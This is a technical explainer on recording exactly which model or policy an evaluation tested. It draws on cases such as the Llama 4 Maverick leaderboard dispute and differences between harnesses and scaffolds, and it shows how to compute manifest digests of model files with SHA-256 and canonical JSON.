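# Recording exactly which model or policy an evaluation tested

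## Why a score needs the identity of the model that earned it

To evaluate an AI system, people or software give it a set of tasks, grade its responses and publish a score. The score applies only to the files and settings used in that test. Publishers nearly always print the score beside a name, but one name can refer to several sets of files at once, or to different files from one month to the next. Attribution means linking a score to the exact system that earned it, precisely enough that someone else can check whether they have the same one. Engineers do this with version labels, which people choose, and digests, which are short values computed from the files.

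### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and posted their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) for anyone to download. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena). Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each entrant, on a scale like the one used for chess players.

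Meta credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which the leaderboard listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that entry ranked second overall and fifth, with 1307 points, under "style control", a correction for things like the length and formatting of answers. The weights available for download were from a different version. LMArena also put the released Maverick to a vote, and on April 12 it ranked 32nd.

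Maverick's fall of thirty places was probably less serious than it sounds. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models on the leaderboard are often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. Still, people who saw the score of 1417 and downloaded Maverick did not get the version that earned that score.

Meta said that it tries out all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* found the answer somewhat evasive, but pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena complained that Meta had not interpreted the rules as it expects providers to, and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the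 entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, in which The Decoder saw long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoticons. LMArena also promised to add the released version and to revise its rules.

Those rules, set by LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the leaderboard, already allowed only publicly released models on the public list, which seems as if it should have helped. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's reply to academic critics, the organisers maintained that they had only ever published results for publicly available models. A model named Llama 4 Maverick was publicly available, but the score of 1417 came from different files than the ones Meta had released under that name.

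### What a name can refer to

An *artefact* is the specific set of files and settings that somebody evaluated, as opposed to its name. The name "Llama 4 Maverick" covers at least three artefacts: the experimental chat version, the released weights, and a compressed copy in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. The compressed copy has its own entry and capability score in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)*. In reinforcement learning and robotics, the artefact usually contains a *policy*, the trained function that maps observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to actions, such as motor commands. Companies also use "policy" for written rules about what a model may do, so "content policy" or "rule set" is a safer term for those.

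An evaluation tests a language model or robot policy together with everything else that shapes its behaviour in the test, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), safety filters and tools. This combination is the *evaluated system*, and deciding what it includes is a separate task.

The *harness* is the software that feeds test items to the system and scores the answers. Changing it can change the score even when the model stays the same. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A" on two multiple-choice tests. The Decoder reported that Scout's score on the company's index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

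A *version string* is a label that people choose, such as "2.3.1" or a dated model name. It identifies a release only by convention, and an engineer can mistakenly give two builds the same string. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider may point at different models over time, which is common for models accessed over the internet. A *snapshot* is one fixed version that is meant never to change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how companies disclose changes to models already in service, distinguishes a family name like "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from an identifier that denotes one immutable snapshot. Even with a snapshot, the customer relies on the provider's word that the model behind the name stays the same.

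A *digest* is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and it changes if any byte of the input changes. Anyone who holds a model's files can therefore check them against a recorded digest without relying on anybody's word. Models usually come as many files (weights, configuration, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces), so engineers write a *manifest*, a list of the files with the digest of each. A digest of the manifest can then identify the whole collection. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, recommends one signed manifest over a separate signature for each file, because separately signed files can become inconsistent with each other.

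The *evaluation record* states the subject, method and outcome of a test. An *attestation* is a signed statement that ties a claim, such as a test result, to an artefact's digest.

### What fails when the record holds only a name

People need attribution when they compare models, re-run a test, decide on a release or hold someone to a claim.

The Maverick case shows how a score can mislead someone comparing models. A developer choosing an open model in April 2025 could have compared Maverick's 1417 with its rivals' scores, then downloaded a different model, the one in 32nd place. Names can also make one model look like two. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) of a model called Aya-Vision-8B to the leaderboard twice, without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One copy scored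 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which quotes slightly different figures, replied that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, since the margins were about 20 points either way, and on the usual Elo scale a 17-point lead means winning roughly 52 votes in 100. But a reader who sees two names and two scores can't tell that the whole gap is noise. Matching digests would have shown that both entries were the same checkpoint.

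Re-running a test correctly is harder than it looks. After Llama 4 launched, several testers found that its Maverick model did noticeably worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed hosting services whose implementations were not yet stable and said he expected them to need several days. He may have been partly right, but the weights were also different. Someone who knew only the model's name could not tell a faulty re-run of the same model from a correct run of a different one. The standard controls for repeatability don't solve this problem. Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) to zero, or fixing the random seed, can reduce variation within a snapshot but cannot guarantee that the same snapshot remains in service.

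Mistakes in release decisions are harder to notice. Near the end of a project, a developer typically has several candidates, each a little better at different things. Singh and colleagues argue that a clear lead on a leaderboard can sway the choice between them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on LMArena in March 2025 alone. They also entered two final-round candidates for a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. Nine other models ranked between them, though the intervals overlap slightly here too. If the log has only "Aya-Vision-32B, candidate" beside the higher score, the person who signs off the release cannot tell which candidate they are approving.

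Choosing among candidates also inflates the winner's score on average, because every measured score is true strength plus some luck, and picking the highest of N scores favours the lucky ones. Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much this matters. LMArena puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in after release. That seems reasonable if the new votes go to the same model that won the private round. If the company releases a different model under the same name, the new votes measure that model instead.

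In robotics, there may be no leaderboard where someone would notice that the tested policy differs from the deployed one. Suppose a team runs its safety tests on a grasping policy labelled 2.3.1 on Monday, trains the policy further on Tuesday to fix one fault, and installs it on Wednesday under the same label. The passing result on file is genuine, but the team never ran those tests on the version now on the robot.

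Someone can be held to a claim about a model only if the claim identifies exactly which model it describes. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes statements of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where P might be a score on a benchmark. If X is just a name, A can respond to any failed check by saying that the checker must have had a different version, and this may be true.

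The leaderboard's rules on this have improved somewhat since the Maverick affair. The version dated September 8 (LMArena, 2025) had no clause on whether the tested and released models were the same. By April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) included one. A provider may now put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test again.

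This is an improvement, but a narrow one, because the clause applies only to that early-release route and calls for a written assurance, not a digest. For a model with open weights, Arena could load the files itself, compute their digest and publish it. Anyone who downloaded the release could then check the assurance in minutes. Checking is much harder when the model stays on the provider's servers, since outsiders never hold the files. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models, and none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in the company's safety documents.

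### What a cryptographic hash function guarantees

A hash function takes a string of bytes of practically any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The calculation uses no secret and no randomness, so the same bytes always give the same digest on any machine. Changing a single bit, even in a file of several hundred gigabytes, changes half of the 256 output bits on average.

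Such a function is *cryptographic* because nobody can feasibly find other bytes with the same digest. Some files must share a digest, since there are far more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 digests. But there is no known shortcut for finding them, so someone who wants to match a given digest has to try inputs until one fits, which takes on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

A dishonest developer has a somewhat easier task, and it is the one that matters most for evaluations. He can prepare both files himself, a good model for the testers and a cheap one for the customers, and needs only to make their digests match. That takes roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine computing a billion billion digests every second would need about ten trillion years. Researchers have found shortcuts for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, and published matching pairs, so neither is fit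 for this purpose.

That leaves accidents. Treat digests as random draws from the 2²⁵⁶ possible values and imagine an archive of a billion different artefacts, n = 10⁹. The number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷,

and any one pair matches with probability 1/2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸. The chance that at least one pair somewhere in the archive matches cannot be larger than the product of the two:

5 × 10¹⁷ × 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁶⁰,

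or about 4 in 10⁶⁰. Somebody who finds the same digest on two entries can safely conclude that the files are the same, or that a person or a script copied the wrong line. The second possibility is the one worth checking.

A model's 64-digit digest does not show whether the model is safe, whether it performs well, or whether its maker has described it honestly. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the same warning about signatures, which can establish where a model came from and that nobody has altered it since, but do not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. An attestation can be correctly signed and unaltered and still contain a false score, though readers can use the signature to identify who made the claim and trust that signer less in future. Digests of the tested and released Maverick files would have shown on the first day that the two differed, but not that Meta had tuned one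 of them for chat.

The evaluator first lists everything that determines how the evaluated system behaves, then computes a digest of the model and its configuration, writes an evaluation record that rejects undefined fields, and looks for undeclared dependencies. Models behind an API need their own methods, because there are no files to hash and an alias may later point to a different model. The last steps are to prove that the recorded model is the one that ran and, before each release, to check the stored result against the version about to be released.

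## Listing everything that determines how the evaluated system behaves

An evaluator can compute digests only for things on a list, so someone has to write the list first. It should cover the weights, everything else that determines how the system behaves, and the test itself, since datasets, graders and simulated environments also have versions.

Most people record far less than the full list. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 published results into one database, and 98% of the rows lack the inference platform, the service that ran the model. Even with each of the 31 reporting formats weighted equally, only 23% of rows on average include a sampling temperature.

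### The parts of a language model system

The first item to list is the *weights*, but a developer saves many versions of them during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots taken at various points, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The test scores it reports are for the final snapshots unless Anthropic specifies otherwise.

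*Numerical precision* is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight and each intermediate result. Compressing a model from sixteen bits to eight or four rounds every weight slightly. The next token usually stays the same, but when two candidates are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then differs. The effect on a score depends on the model and the test, so a compressed copy needs its own test. Outsiders may not know that they have a compressed copy. Abraham and Bucknall found that companies hosting other developers' models often don't fully disclose compression.

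The *tokenizer* and the *chat template* are small files that normally come with the weights. The template wraps each message in markers that show the model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Slightly wrong markers are easy to miss because the model still writes fluent text, though it does somewhat worse.

The *inference engine* is the program that runs the weights, such as vLLM or Hugging Face's transformers library, and it can drastically change a model's score. Batzner and colleagues re-ran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, on three small open models and compared the new scores with the official ones item by item. One model, Pythia-6.9B, had an official score of zero on a test of reasoning in natural language. The official run had apparently gone through the hosting company Together AI, and every answer came back with a line break at the start. HELM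 treated a line break as the end of an answer, so it recorded every answer as empty. When the researchers ran Pythia on their own machine with transformers, the answers were not cut off, and a few were right.

That case could be explained only because the official run's lower-level files still existed. Some of Pythia's answers also differed elsewhere, but the records were not good enough to show whether the cause was the checkpoint, the compression, the precision, the tokenizer or the code that generates the text.

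*Sampling settings* include the temperature, the maximum length of an answer and the number of attempts. On WikiFact, a HELM test of factual knowledge, the official and re-run scores matched in about 92% of cases for all three models. That looks like a fault, but HELM draws the WikiFact answers at temperature 1, so two runs ought to differ. If a model has probability p of getting an item right in any one run, two independent runs agree with probability

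p² + (1 − p)²,

which is about 0.92 when p = 0.04. Chance alone would therefore produce the observed match for a model that succeeds on roughly one item in 25. (Items vary in difficulty, which raises the agreement by twice the variance of p, so the true success rate could be higher.) The two runs weren't quite the same, either. The official records hold one answer per question, and the researchers' own run kept five.

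Reasoning models have a further setting, *effort*, which controls how much they think before they answer. Higher effort does not always improve results. On FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software projects, Anthropic reports 63.6% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort and lower scores above that. At higher effort the model more often made small unrequested edits in other files, and the grader fails any solution that does so. Anthropic's standard configuration also uses "default sampling settings", but defaults can change, so the evaluator should record the actual values.

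The list should include the full *system prompt*. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, made such responses less frequent. An evaluator who tests the model through the API without those instructions is testing a system that behaves differently from the one on claude.ai. Outsiders generally cannot inspect the prompts that providers use in production.

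*Safety classifiers* are separate models that screen requests or answers, and a provider may send a flagged request to a different, *fallback* model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 sends certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A score for "Fable 5" on a biology test could therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. Evaluators can address this by recording which model answered each item, if the provider reveals it. None of the nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied showed in their responses how they had routed a request.

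Finally there are the *tools*, such as web search or code execution, and the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model work in many steps by running its tool calls, returning the results and deciding when to stop. Tools raised Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, from 60.9% to 65.0%. Scaffolds can matter far more. Batzner and colleagues compare two of them on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for agents:

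| Model | Claude Code | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.5 looks worse than Opus 4.1 when tested with CORE-Agent, but far better when tested with Claude Code.

### The parts of a control policy

A robot policy has few settings and no system prompt, but omitting one of those settings from the record can do just as much harm. Training code saves a checkpoint every so many steps, and in reinforcement learning performance often rises and falls between checkpoints. "The trained policy" could mean the last checkpoint or the best one, and the *checkpoint step* identifies which one was tested.

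*Observation-normalisation statistics* are the easiest item to lose. Training code usually rescales each sensor reading x to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings so far, and it often saves these statistics in a separate file from the network. If a joint angle has a mean of 0.5 radians and a standard deviation of 0.1, readings of 0.6 and 0.4 should reach the network as 1.0 and −1.0. If someone loads the network without the statistics, and the code falls back on a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the network receives 0.6 and 0.4 instead. The robot then moves wrongly even though the network file is correct. The record should also state whether the statistics were frozen, because the policy changes slightly during the test if the code keeps updating them.

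*Action scaling* converts the network's output, often a number between −1 and 1, into a physical command. An output of 0.5 becomes 10 newton-metres of torque if the limit is 20 newton-metres, and 20 if the limit is 40.

*Control frequency* is how often the policy acts. If each command can move a gripper by up to one centimetre, the gripper can move at up to 50 centimetres per second with 50 commands a second, but only 25 with half as many. At the lower frequency, the policy also gets fresh sensor readings half as often. The resulting drop in completed grasps depends on the task and can only be measured by testing at the frequency the robot will use.

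### The parts of the test

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA 65B scored far below the figure Meta had published for it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs that administer MMLU and reported the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with HELM, 63.6 with MMLU's original code, and 48.8 with EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used.

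The questions were the same, and the prompts differed by only a few words. The programs also had different ways of deciding what the model had answered:

- The benchmark authors' code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else entirely.
- HELM had the model write its answer, so it scored nothing if it wrote anything other than the right letter.
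- The lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

The harness lowered some models' scores but raised others. GPT-NeoX-20B rose from 25.6% with HELM, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 33.3% with the harness. Falcon 40B scored well below LLaMA 65B in the other two programs but overtook it in the harness, with 52.7%. Scoring rules may not be the whole explanation. A user on Hugging Face's forum relayed a developer's account of a tokenisation problem in the harness that hurt LLaMA models in particular, though this is thin evidence.

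Volunteers later changed the lm-evaluation-harness to match the original code. HELM's method has also changed. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes moving away from an approach in the older HELM Classic and using the same prompts for every model except Claude. A harness's name is therefore not enough to identify the version used. Hugging Face properly identified both HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness by publishing the *commit* for each, which is the identifier of one exact state of the source code.

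A metric's name can also be ambiguous. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B's perplexity on one standard text and got 5.47 from one program and 8.79 from another. Both programs computed the same total prediction error, but the first divided it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words.

For open-ended answers, the *grader* is often another language model. On DRACO, a test of research reports, the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking, according to the benchmark's creators. Anthropic switched to Claude Opus 4.6 because the original grader, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, and it warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones. A record that names only the benchmark would not show that the grader had changed.

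The record should include the *dataset* version and a list of the items used. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because even the original program failed too many of the hidden tests. It also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in the physics benchmark CritPt, and reports the result as CritPT-Corrected. The new name helps readers distinguish that score from one on the original set.

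Two widely used projects number the versions of their tests to show when results may not be comparable. Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments for reinforcement learning, ends each environment's name with a version number, as in CartPole-v1, and its maintainers raise the number when a change could affect results. In CartPole, a policy balances a pole on a cart and earns one point per step. The limit is 200 steps in version 0 and 500 in version 1, so a perfect policy's score depends on the version. The lm-evaluation-harness prints each task's version number beside the score, and its maintainers raise the number when a change breaks comparison with earlier results.

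Such numbers are useful, but they depend on somebody noticing that a change matters. The HELM re-run included Entity-Matching, a test in which a model judges whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both runs used 1,000 listing pairs with identical numbering, but no pair was the same in both runs. The test code uses a fixed random seed to pick pairs from a table, and a newer version of pandas, a general-purpose library for handling tables, puts the rows in a different order. Anyone who compared the runs by item number would have been comparing answers to different questions. Few people would think to list pandas, and finding components like it requires separate methods.

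A *container image*, a packaged copy of an operating system and its libraries, fixes most of these versions together. The record should include the image's digest, because the image's owner can later attach the same tag to a different image. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, and none gave a digest. The audit was small and had a single scorer, but checking for a digest takes less judgement than scoring most of the other items. They also ask for the run date, in case the model's name is an alias.

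### One model, two harnesses, two scores

When a model works over many steps, the harness can do part of the system's job. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this *compaction*).

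The two famous scores differ in effort as well as harness. Astra earned 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter at "high", which is one or two settings lower. At maximum effort, its Provider Adapter score was 98.6%, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. Effort mattered much more in the Standard harness, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than in the Provider Adapter, where every setting gave at least 96.7%.

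OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticized the Standard harness. The score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI argues that without these settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way.

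Many people then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the comparison that spread, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge jump from 7.8%.

### Drawing the boundary

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same interface, and the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. OpenAI recommends its own settings for comparisons too, arguing that they match how people use its models. That is a good argument for a claim about ChatGPT, but a weaker one for a claim about which company has the better weights, since one company might just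 have better software for managing memory.

So the evaluator should start from the sentence that the result is meant to support:

- "These weights can do X" is a claim about the weights alone. The prompt, scaffold and settings are test equipment, and a fair comparison gives rival models equivalent equipment.
- "This model, with its safeguards, does X" brings the classifiers, the fallback model and the provider's standing instructions into the evaluated system.
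- "This product does X" also brings in the application's own tools, stored documents and routing. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a provider's chatbot may behave differently from its API, and that it can even substitute another model partway through a session.

The record should include everything that affects the system's behavior, wherever the boundary of the evaluated system is drawn, because someone repeating the test needs all of it. The boundary determines which changes make the result obsolete. For example, adding a new safety classifier means that a claim about the product must be tested again, while a claim about the weights still holds.

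A record of the weights alone would not distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in fields like biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of them in Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error between 1.6 and 2 points, so the gap is roughly two standard errors of the difference. The gap could be luck, but the safeguards are a more likely cause because some of the tasks involve computational biology.

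Anthropic chooses between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 based on what an evaluation is meant to measure, and says which one it tested. An evaluator needs Mythos 5.1 or something even less restricted to judge whether the weights could help somebody build a weapon, because Fable 5.1's safeguards would hide the ability. Fable 5.1 is the right choice for judging what a member of the public can get from the model.

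Even so, the name "Mythos 5.1" doesn't identify exactly which system was tested. Anthropic writes in one place that it "has no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive safeguards". Perhaps the tested version had none and the released version has some, so the name refers to two systems. A list of the classifiers switched on during each test would show whether this is the case.

The table gives the identifier for each component and who can provide it. For a closed model, many entries have to come from the provider, and an outside evaluator should write "unknown" where the provider won't disclose them.

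| Component | Identifier to record | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Repository and commit, or snapshot name; digest of the files | Anyone with the files; otherwise the provider |
| Numerical precision | Number format and compression method | Whoever runs the model |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Commit and digest of each file | Anyone with the files; otherwise the provider |
| Inference engine | Name and version, or hosting service and run date | Whoever runs the model |
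| Sampling settings | Every value, including effort, length limit and number of attempts | Evaluator; provider for hidden defaults |
| System prompt | Full text | Evaluator for their own; provider for the product's |
| Safety classifiers | Name, version and threshold of each one switched on | Provider |
| Routing and fallback models | Every model that may answer, and which one answered each item | Provider |
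| Tools and scaffold | Commit, list of tools, stopping rule | Evaluator; provider for a product |
| Policy checkpoint | Training step and digest of the file | Team that trained the policy |
| Observation normalisation | File of means and deviations; frozen or updating | Team that trained the policy |
| Action scaling and control frequency | Limits with units; commands per second | Training team and robot operator |
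| Harness | Commit and settings | Evaluator |
| Dataset | Version, task version number and list of items | Evaluator |
| Grader | Commit, or judge model's snapshot and prompt | Evaluator; provider for a closed judge |
| Test environment | Versioned name, such as CartPole-v1; container digest | Evaluator |

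## Computing a digest of the model and its configuration

After listing the components, the evaluator can use a single identifier for all those that exist as files: the digest of their manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this value a root hash and suggests using it to refer to the whole model in other documents.

### The procedure

1. Put every file that the inference engine will read into one folder. For a language model that means weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template. For a robot policy it means the network, the normalisation statistics and the action limits.
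2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file from its bytes exactly as stored.
3. Sort the files by path. Paths should be relative to the folder, with forward slashes, so that the result is the same on every machine.
4. Write the paths and digests into a manifest in canonical form, which means one agreed way of writing data as bytes.
5. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the manifest. This is the model's digest.

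Suppose a small language model has five files. One describes the network's architecture, two hold the weights, one holds the tokenizer's vocabulary and one holds the chat template. Call their digests D1 to D5. The manifest is a single line of text, wrapped here to fit the page:

```
{"algorithm":"sha256","files":{"config.json":"D1",
"model-00001-of-00002.safetensors":"D2",
"model-00002-of-00002.safetensors":"D3",
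"tokenizer.json":"D4","tokenizer_config.json":"D5"}}
```

M is the digest of that line. If somebody edits one marker in the chat template, D5 and M both change. Two people who get different values of M can then compare their manifests and see that only tokenizer_config.json differs, which is much more useful than knowing only that something in the folder differs.

Joining all the files end to end and hashing the result, without a manifest, can give two different sets of files the same digest. For example, moving the last byte of one file to the start of the next leaves the joined bytes unchanged. The digest also doesn't cover file names. The Coalition for Secure AI does accept a single hash for small models.

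Some of the configuration, including the temperature, the system prompt and the list of active classifiers, doesn't come as files in the model's folder. The evaluator can write these settings and M into a second document, then hash it to get a digest S for the evaluated system. The record should keep M and S separate. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic would get two values of S but only one of M, provided the other model files match. A claim about the weights should cite M, and a claim about the model with its safeguards should cite S.

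### Canonical form

JSON, the text format of the manifest above, allows many ways to write the same data. For example, programs can include or omit a space after each colon, and can write a temperature as 0.7 or 0.70. Any program that reads the JSON will treat these versions as equal, but their bytes differ, so their digests differ.

*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a single way to write any piece of JSON. There is no whitespace between elements, keys are sorted at every level, and each number is written in only one way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. The document is informational, not an official internet standard. Several open-source libraries implement it, and using one of them is safer than reimplementing the rules.

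Rundgren and colleagues order keys by the numeric codes of their characters, regardless of the computer's language settings. This puts "tokenizer.json" before "tokenizer_config.json", because a full stop has a lower code than an underscore. Many sorting programs set to English put them the other way round, so two engineers with identical files could get different values of M if their computers sort differently.

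A few problems remain even with a correct library:

- The library sorts keys but leaves lists in their existing order, because order can carry meaning. The manifest above uses paths as keys. If it held a list of files instead, the engineer would have to sort the list first.
- Numbers have limited precision. The format can't tell 9007199254740993 from 9007199254740992, so two runs with those random seeds would get the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long integers as text.
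- The letter "é" can be one character, or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen and give different digests. Plain file names without accents avoid the problem.
- A settings file that omits the temperature and one that gives the default value describe the same run, but they have different digests. Writing out every value solves this.

Canonical form is for documents that the evaluator's own software generates, such as the manifest and the settings. A file like config.json already exists as bytes, and the engineer should hash those bytes unchanged. This works for any file, whatever its format, but it causes some false alarms. Re-indenting config.json in a text editor changes M without changing the model's behaviour, and Git, the standard version-control program, can do the same on Windows by converting the line endings of text files.

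### Hashing large files in parallel

A model with 700 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 1.4 terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing it takes

1.4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁹ bytes per second = 1,400 seconds,

or about 23 minutes. SHA-256 works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes and needs the result from each block before it can start the next, so a second processor core can't speed up work on the same file. It can take a different file, though. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 gigabytes. A 1.4-terabyte model would then come as about 70 files, enough to keep many cores busy.

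For one enormous file, engineers use a *hash tree*. They cut the file into pieces p₁ to pₖ, hash the pieces in parallel, and hash the resulting list:

D = H(H(p₁) ‖ H(p₂) ‖ … ‖ H(pₖ)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Cutting 1.4 terabytes into pieces of one gigabyte gives 1,400 digests of 32 bytes each. That is about 45 kilobytes, which takes no noticeable time to hash. The manifest extends the tree by one level, since M is a digest computed from the digests of the files.

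If n cores each hash h bytes per second and the storage delivers b bytes per second, the time is roughly

size ÷ min(n × h, b).

Eight cores that each hash one gigabyte per second take just under three minutes if the storage delivers eight gigabytes per second. If the storage delivers only two, they take almost twelve minutes, and adding cores won't help.

The record must state the size of the pieces, because cutting the same file into one-gigabyte or two-gigabyte pieces gives different values of D. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a widely used tool that hashes whole files by default but can instead list a digest for every one-gigabyte shard, as documented in *model_signing.hashing*. The tool's chunk size setting, normally one megabyte, is the amount it reads at a time and does not affect the digest. BLAKE3, a newer hash function that the tool supports, uses a tree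 with a fixed piece size, so its digest is the same however many cores share the work.

A separate digest for each file lets a user check only the files they need. Model hubs often offer the same weights in several formats, and someone who loads one format shouldn't have to download and hash the others. Red Hat makes a weaker argument for separate digests, that verifying one signature over an entire model requires loading all of it into memory. That seems wrong, at least for the hashing, since a program that reads a megabyte at a time needs very little memory.

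An engine has to read all the weights from storage before it can run the model. Computing the digest during that read adds little delay if the processors can keep up. This leaves much less reason to skip the check, even for a very large model.

### Version strings, Git identifiers and digests

Most teams already have several identifiers for a model. These identifiers differ in what they cover and in whether someone can later reassign them.

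| Identifier | What determines it | Can it refer to different content later? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version string | A person's choice | Yes, by mistake or by overwriting a release | Any change that nobody relabels |
| Git tag | A name that somebody attaches to a commit | Yes, the owner can move it | The same things as a commit |
| Git commit | Hash of the tracked files, history, author, date and message | Not without an attack on the hash function | Files outside the repository |
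| Container image digest | Hash of the list of the image's layers and settings | No | Weights and settings supplied when the container starts |
| File digest | Hash of one file's bytes | No | Every other file |
| Manifest digest (M) | Hash of the list of files and their digests | No | Files that are not on the list |

A Git commit identifies a particular state of a project, but its hash is a poor test of whether two states are equal. The hash covers the date and message as well as the files, so two commits with identical files can have different identifiers. Large weight files usually stay outside Git's normal storage, and the repository replaces each one with a small pointer file containing the SHA-256 digest of the real file. The commit therefore still identifies the weights indirectly.

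Rebuilding a container image from the same recipe often gives a new digest because the files have new timestamps. One digest can also cover a list of images for different types of processor, so two machines may run different software under the same digest. An evaluator who uses such a digest should also record the type of processor. Many teams keep the weights outside the image and attach them when the container starts, so the image digest doesn't cover them. ModelPack, a specification from the cloud software foundation CNCF (2025), covers packaging and distributing the models themselves.

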